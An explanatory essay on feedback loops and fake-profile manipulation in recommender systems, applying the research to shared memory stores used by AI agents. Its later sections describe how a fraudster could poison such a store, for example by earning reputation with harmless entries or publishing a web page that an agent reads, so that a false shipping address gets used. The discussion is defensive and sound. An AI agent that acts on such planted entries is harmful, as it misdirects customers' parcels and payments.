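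Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of other people. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes the underlying assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. A user-based system finds the people whose ratings most resemble a user's own and averages their ratings of a film that the user hasn't seen. An item-based system looks for films that receive similar ratings, and neither kind of system needs information about a film's content.

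### How a recommender narrows its own evidence

Suppose two films are equally good, but the first few viewers happen to choose one of them. The recommender ranks that film higher, more people choose it because it appears first, and the next round of training counts those choices as evidence that people prefer it. Hardly anyone watches the other film, so there is too little data to show that the ranking was wrong.

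In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop with 100 users. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user chose one item, favouring those near the top of the list of recommendations. A user would choose the tenth item over the top one only if it appealed to them about six times as much. The simulation compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system that had exact data on how much each user would enjoy each item.

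When the recommenders trained only once, users with similar tastes briefly chose more of the same items than they would have under the ideal system. This excess overlap kept growing when the recommenders retrained every round on the choices they had influenced, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who had become most like their nearest neighbours tended to enjoy their choices less, so the average obscured a loss that fell mainly on people with unusual tastes.

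The simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them, so a recommender could add little to what they knew. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how much recommenders help real people. It is better evidence that repeated training can make behaviour more uniform than people's tastes justify.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied a different loop, in which recommendations change what a person likes. They gave a single user an interest μ in each item. The user clicks on an item with probability

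1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

and each click or refusal then moves μ by a small fixed step. With the largest step in the simulation, 0.01, a user who starts out indifferent and clicks 100 times more often than not goes from a 50% chance of clicking to 73%.

Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if μ drifts arbitrarily far from where it started. They proved that, under mild conditions, μ drifts this way for any item the system keeps showing forever. They also simulated five recommenders that each showed five items at a time from a pool of 100. Within 5,000 steps, all except the random one had narrowed both what they showed and what the user liked most to the same five items. Systems with perfect predictions of the user's interests narrowed faster than systems that were still learning them.

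In the simulation, adding a little randomness to a perfect predictor sped up the narrowing, because the system happened to find items that were even more habit-forming. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the narrowing. The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a pool of items that kept growing, so that no item had to appear indefinitely.

A simulation suggests that the size of these effects depends heavily on the setting. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories, then simulated two years with monthly retraining. It tested eight recommenders and varied how often users followed the recommendations. For three of the recommenders on Amazon, users' purchases overlapped more than twice as much when users always followed the recommendations as when they never did. On Last.fm, the largest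 increase in overlap was about 15%.

Each simulated user's choices became less varied over time at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. The simulated users drew 40% of their unaided options from things they had often chosen before, which would narrow their habits by itself. A developer who saw agents reusing fewer and fewer memory entries would have the same difficulty working out why.

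A shared memory store could develop a similar loop. If an agent reads only the five highest-ranked entries, a better entry in sixth place is never used, so the system gets no evidence that it is better. A store that ranks entries only by how well they match a query is less prone to this, because past use doesn't affect the ranking. But GitHub Copilot deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, and *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* tested a rule that deletes rarely used records. Either rule could delete a good entry because the system had never retrieved it. Agents also tend to follow their own past outputs, which would strengthen the loop.

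### One extra video on a live platform

The best field evidence comes from a campaign that had the opposite of its intended effect. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed an experiment that a large Chinese video platform ran in 2022. For about a week, the platform boosted short videos of celebrities telling people to go to bed between 1 and 5 a.m. each night. The boost applied to a random 10% of users and stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

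Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the boost ended, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. People who never opened the app at night showed no change, as expected if the boost caused the increase.

The paper's explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign forced it to show them more, and it learned from their response. This fits the changes in users' feeds, where the shares of categories related to celebrity entertainment generally rose. However, Luo and colleagues could not observe this learning directly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos rose by 3.9% relative to the control group,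 while the share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that users liked celebrity content. The feeds might also have changed because people who stayed up later watched different things at that hour.

Whatever the mechanism, a small change in exposure had effects that lasted for weeks, and the platform could detect them only because it had randomly excluded most users from the change. A one-week test of a new memory rule could likewise miss most of the rule's effect on what agents later store and retrieve.

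### Exploration, logged probabilities and held-out users

Random exploration would mean sometimes giving an agent an entry that the store wouldn't normally return. ShareMem, for example, ranks up to 50 candidate lessons and keeps five. In a tenth of retrievals, it could replace the fifth with a random pick from the other 45. Each of those 45 would then have a 1 in 450 chance of being read in a given retrieval, compared with none now.

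Exploration is reasonable when a mistake wastes a few minutes, but not when an agent is about to ship a parcel or erase a database table. A developer could restrict exploration to tasks that the agent can undo, or to test copies of the customer's system.

A store would also need to log the probability with which it selected each entry, not just what agents retrieved, because some entries are retrieved for easier tasks than others. Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms at least record information about the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour. In their preliminary tests, reweighting the data to allow for the recommender's influence both increased enjoyment and reduced excess similarity.

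The standard correction divides each success by the probability that the system would have selected that entry in that situation. For an entry e and N sessions,

V(e) = (1/N) × Σ r(e) × y / p(e)

where r(e) is 1 if the store retrieved the entry and 0 otherwise, y is 1 if the task succeeded, and p(e) is the logged probability. V(e) estimates how often tasks would succeed if every session used that entry.

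Suppose a store holds two fixes for failing exports and gives an agent one of them at random. In sessions with recent versions of the program, the agent gets fix A 90% of the time. In sessions with older versions, which are harder to repair, it gets fix B 90% of the time. There are 1,000 sessions of each kind.

| | Recent versions | Older versions | Plain success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
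| Fix A | Works in 720 of 900 | Works in 30 of 100 | 75% | 55% |
| Fix B | Works in 90 of 100 | Works in 360 of 900 | 45% | 65% |

Fix B is better by ten percentage points on both kinds of version, but its raw success rate is much worse because it is used on the difficult cases. A rule that deletes records with poor results would probably delete it. With the logged probabilities, the store could rank the two fixes correctly.

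The correction works only if every entry had some chance of selection. A store that always retrieves the best five matches gives each entry a probability of 0 or 1, and no formula can estimate how an entry would have done in sessions where it had no chance. The store therefore needs both exploration and logging. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because each success of an entry with a 1 in 450 chance would be counted 450 times, and a single lucky session could make the entry look excellent.

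Held-out users can show whether the shared store helps at all. The software company could choose some firms at random and let their agents use only private memory. Without such a group, the company could not tell whether a rise in successful repairs came from the shared store, a better model or an easier month. The held-out firms would also provide data that the shared store had not influenced, which would be useful for testing replacements. Chaney and colleagues warn that data collected under one recommender favours similar recommenders. Old sessions from a shared store would likewise probably favour memory systems that retrieve the same entries.

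The held-out group would have to be large, because sharing lessons raised ShareMem's scores by zero to four points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 63% at the usual significance level, the company would need about 4,100 tasks in each group, and more if tasks from the same firm resemble one another. The held-out firms would also go without whatever benefit the store provides.

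Exploration makes manipulation easier, though. One of the methods that Jiang and colleagues tested always shows new items first, and it was among the slowest to narrow. In a memory store, that rule would help a fraudster because every new entry would be read.

### Fake profiles

Lam and Riedl measured how far fake users could distort film recommendations. They used about a million ratings that 7,463 people gave to 3,404 films on the website MovieLens, and added 25 to 100 fake users. The more effective fakes rated most films close to each film's average, which made them resemble many real people, and gave the top rating to 22 target films.

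Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations contained an average of 0.57 target films under the user-based method. With 100 fakes, this rose to about 11.5, roughly half of the target films. The item-based method was much more resistant, with an average of fewer than one target film per list even after the strongest attempt to promote them.

The fake users made up only about 1% of all users, but each rated every film, so they supplied about a quarter of all ratings. Lam and Riedl did not try to hide the attack, and an operator who checked how many films each user had rated would have caught it. But the usual measure of quality, the average error of the predictions, rose by at most 0.023 on a five-point scale, because the attack affected few films.

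Real platforms have had similar problems. In 2002, according to Van Roy and Yan, somebody manipulated Amazon's recommendations so that people who looked at a book by a well-known Christian evangelist saw a sex manual for gay men. Attackers now use language models to write more convincing fake reviews, according to Data Skeptic's *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a podcast summary.

*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that nearest-neighbour methods are highly susceptible to manipulation and introduces alternatives that are relatively robust. Agents usually use a nearest-neighbour method too, since they retrieve the memory entries closest to a query.

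### Earning influence

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a defence that doesn't try to recognise fake profiles. Each new rater gets very little influence, and earns more by improving the predictions. They set out the reasoning in a 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. For each person who receives recommendations, the system does the following:

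1. It gives every rater a small starting allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities it must withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate.
2. When a rater rates an item, it notes the current prediction and works out how much the rating would change it.
3. It shrinks the change so that, even in the worst case, the added error can't exceed the rater's allowance.
4. When the recipient later rates the item, it checks whether the change brought the prediction closer to the truth.
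5. It adds any improvement to the rater's allowance and subtracts any damage.

A rater can therefore do at most c/n net damage, and n fake identities can do at most c in total. This holds whatever ratings they give and however few honest raters there are, subject to what Resnick and Sami call mild technical assumptions about the attack.

A simplified example shows how a newcomer's influence grows. Let predictions run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and measure error as the square of the distance from the truth. If B is the newcomer's allowance, the system moves its prediction q towards the newcomer's rating r by a share w:

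new prediction = q + w(r − q), where w is B or 1, whichever is smaller

A full move can add at most 1 to the error, and a partial move can add at most w, so the damage can't exceed B. Suppose n is 100 and c is 1, so the starting allowance is 0.01. The system predicts 0.5 for every item, and the newcomer correctly rates each one as good.

| Item | Newcomer's share of influence | Prediction after the rating | Reduction in error |
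|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 0.525 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 34.1% | 0.670 | 0.141 |
| 13 | 88.7% | 0.944 | 0.247 |
| 14 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.250 |

The allowance grows by nearly half with each correct rating at first, so the newcomer has full influence after 13 correct ratings. A fraudster could earn full influence the same way and then start lying. By then the allowance would be about 1.13, and the lies could do that much damage. But the fraudster would already have made improvements totaling 1.12, so the net loss would be 0.01.

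Limiting each user's influence only until they prove reliable is less wasteful than setting a fixed limit, as differential privacy does. Resnick and Sami point out that a rater who wants influence does best by rating honestly.

### What protection must throw away

The limiter discards most of an honest newcomer's input because nothing yet distinguishes the newcomer from a fraudster. The newcomer in the example would have reduced the total error on the first 13 items by 3.25 with full influence from the start, but the limiter allowed a reduction of only 1.12.

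A newcomer's wait for full influence grows much more slowly than the number of fake identities the system must withstand. If the system had to withstand 10,000 fakes instead of 100, with the same limit on total damage, the starting allowance would be 0.0001, and the newcomer would need 24 correct ratings instead of 13.

Resnick and Sami proved that when the limiter keeps the damage from n fake raters below c, the information it discards from each honest rater grows no faster than log(n/c). In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, Resnick and Sami (2008) then proved that no other method can do fundamentally better, because in the worst case any system with the same protection must discard information in proportion to log(n/c) from each honest rater. The proof considers attackers who guess at random. A system needs many ratings to distinguish a lucky guesser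 from a knowledgeable rater, and until it has them, it must treat the two alike.

Therefore, no useful recommender can give this guarantee against an unlimited number of identities, because it would have to ignore honest people completely. A memory store that lets anybody create accounts for free will probably have the same problem. The software company is less exposed, because its customers have contracts and a fraudster has to pay for each extra identity.

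The guarantee could cover more. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do and protects every group of honest users at once, even when the groups want incompatible things. That would suit a memory store shared by customers who disagree about how to round an invoice.

### Ratings compared with sentences

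Origin tracking can't tell Alder's fix from a malicious customer's entry. The influence limiter might be able to, by keeping a record of whose entries have helped Cedar in the past. Several features of agent memory make this method harder to apply than it is for film recommendations.

A recommender system can give a rating 1% of its normal weight, but if the fraudster's returns address is in an agent's context window, the agent may use all of it. The store could instead show a newcomer's entry in 1% of relevant sessions, log that probability, and raise it as successes came in. This would combine exploration with a limit on influence, but it would be very slow for rare problems. If 1,000 firms together meet an export fault 200 times a year, their agents would read Alder's fix about twice in the first year. Testing the fix on copies of the program would give it a track record much sooner.

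A memory store could also limit what an agent may do with a newcomer's entry, rather than how often the entry appears. The agent could read the entry immediately but use it only for steps it can reverse. This is the authority limit that supporters of origin tracking want, except that here either good results or a user's confirmation would raise it.

Errors in a memory store also vary much more in severity than errors in film recommendations. The limiter measures all damage as prediction error, so a fraudster could build up a good record with harmless formatting tips, then use it to get one false address accepted. To prevent this, the store would have to measure allowances in terms of harm to users. If a misdirected parcel takes a firm 20 hours to sort out, a contributor's entries should have saved that firm 20 hours before one of them can put a parcel at risk. Few contributors would reach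 that threshold, so addresses and payments would usually still need separate confirmation.

The limiter also depends on learning the outcome. A film recommender learns it when the user rates the film, but Birch may lose many parcels before it hears that any are missing. To be safe, until the supplier reported that the parts had arrived, the store could treat each shipment as having gone wrong and deduct the 20 hours. A language model's assessment of the result would be a poor substitute for the supplier's report, because a fraudster could gain influence by manipulating that assessment.

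The limiter would help Cedar least while Cedar is a new customer, which is when it most needs protection. The limiter scores raters separately for each recipient, or for each group that receives identical recommendations, and a new customer has no outcomes to score them on. Treating all the firms as one group would solve this, but a fraudster could then earn influence by helping Alder and use it against Cedar. Resnick and Sami list safely combining evidence from several recipients as an open problem.

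They also count only the immediate effect of a rating, not how it may distort later predictions. That omission would be more serious for memory, where agents copy entries into other entries. The store would need lineage records to attribute the later damage to the original entry.

Finally, the false address comes from Birch, an honest customer that may have an excellent record, rather than from a newcomer. A limiter that gave credit to firms would let the fraudster use Birch's reputation by publishing a web page that Birch's agent reads. The store would have to give the credit to the website instead, and a fraudster can set up new websites far more cheaply than new customer accounts.
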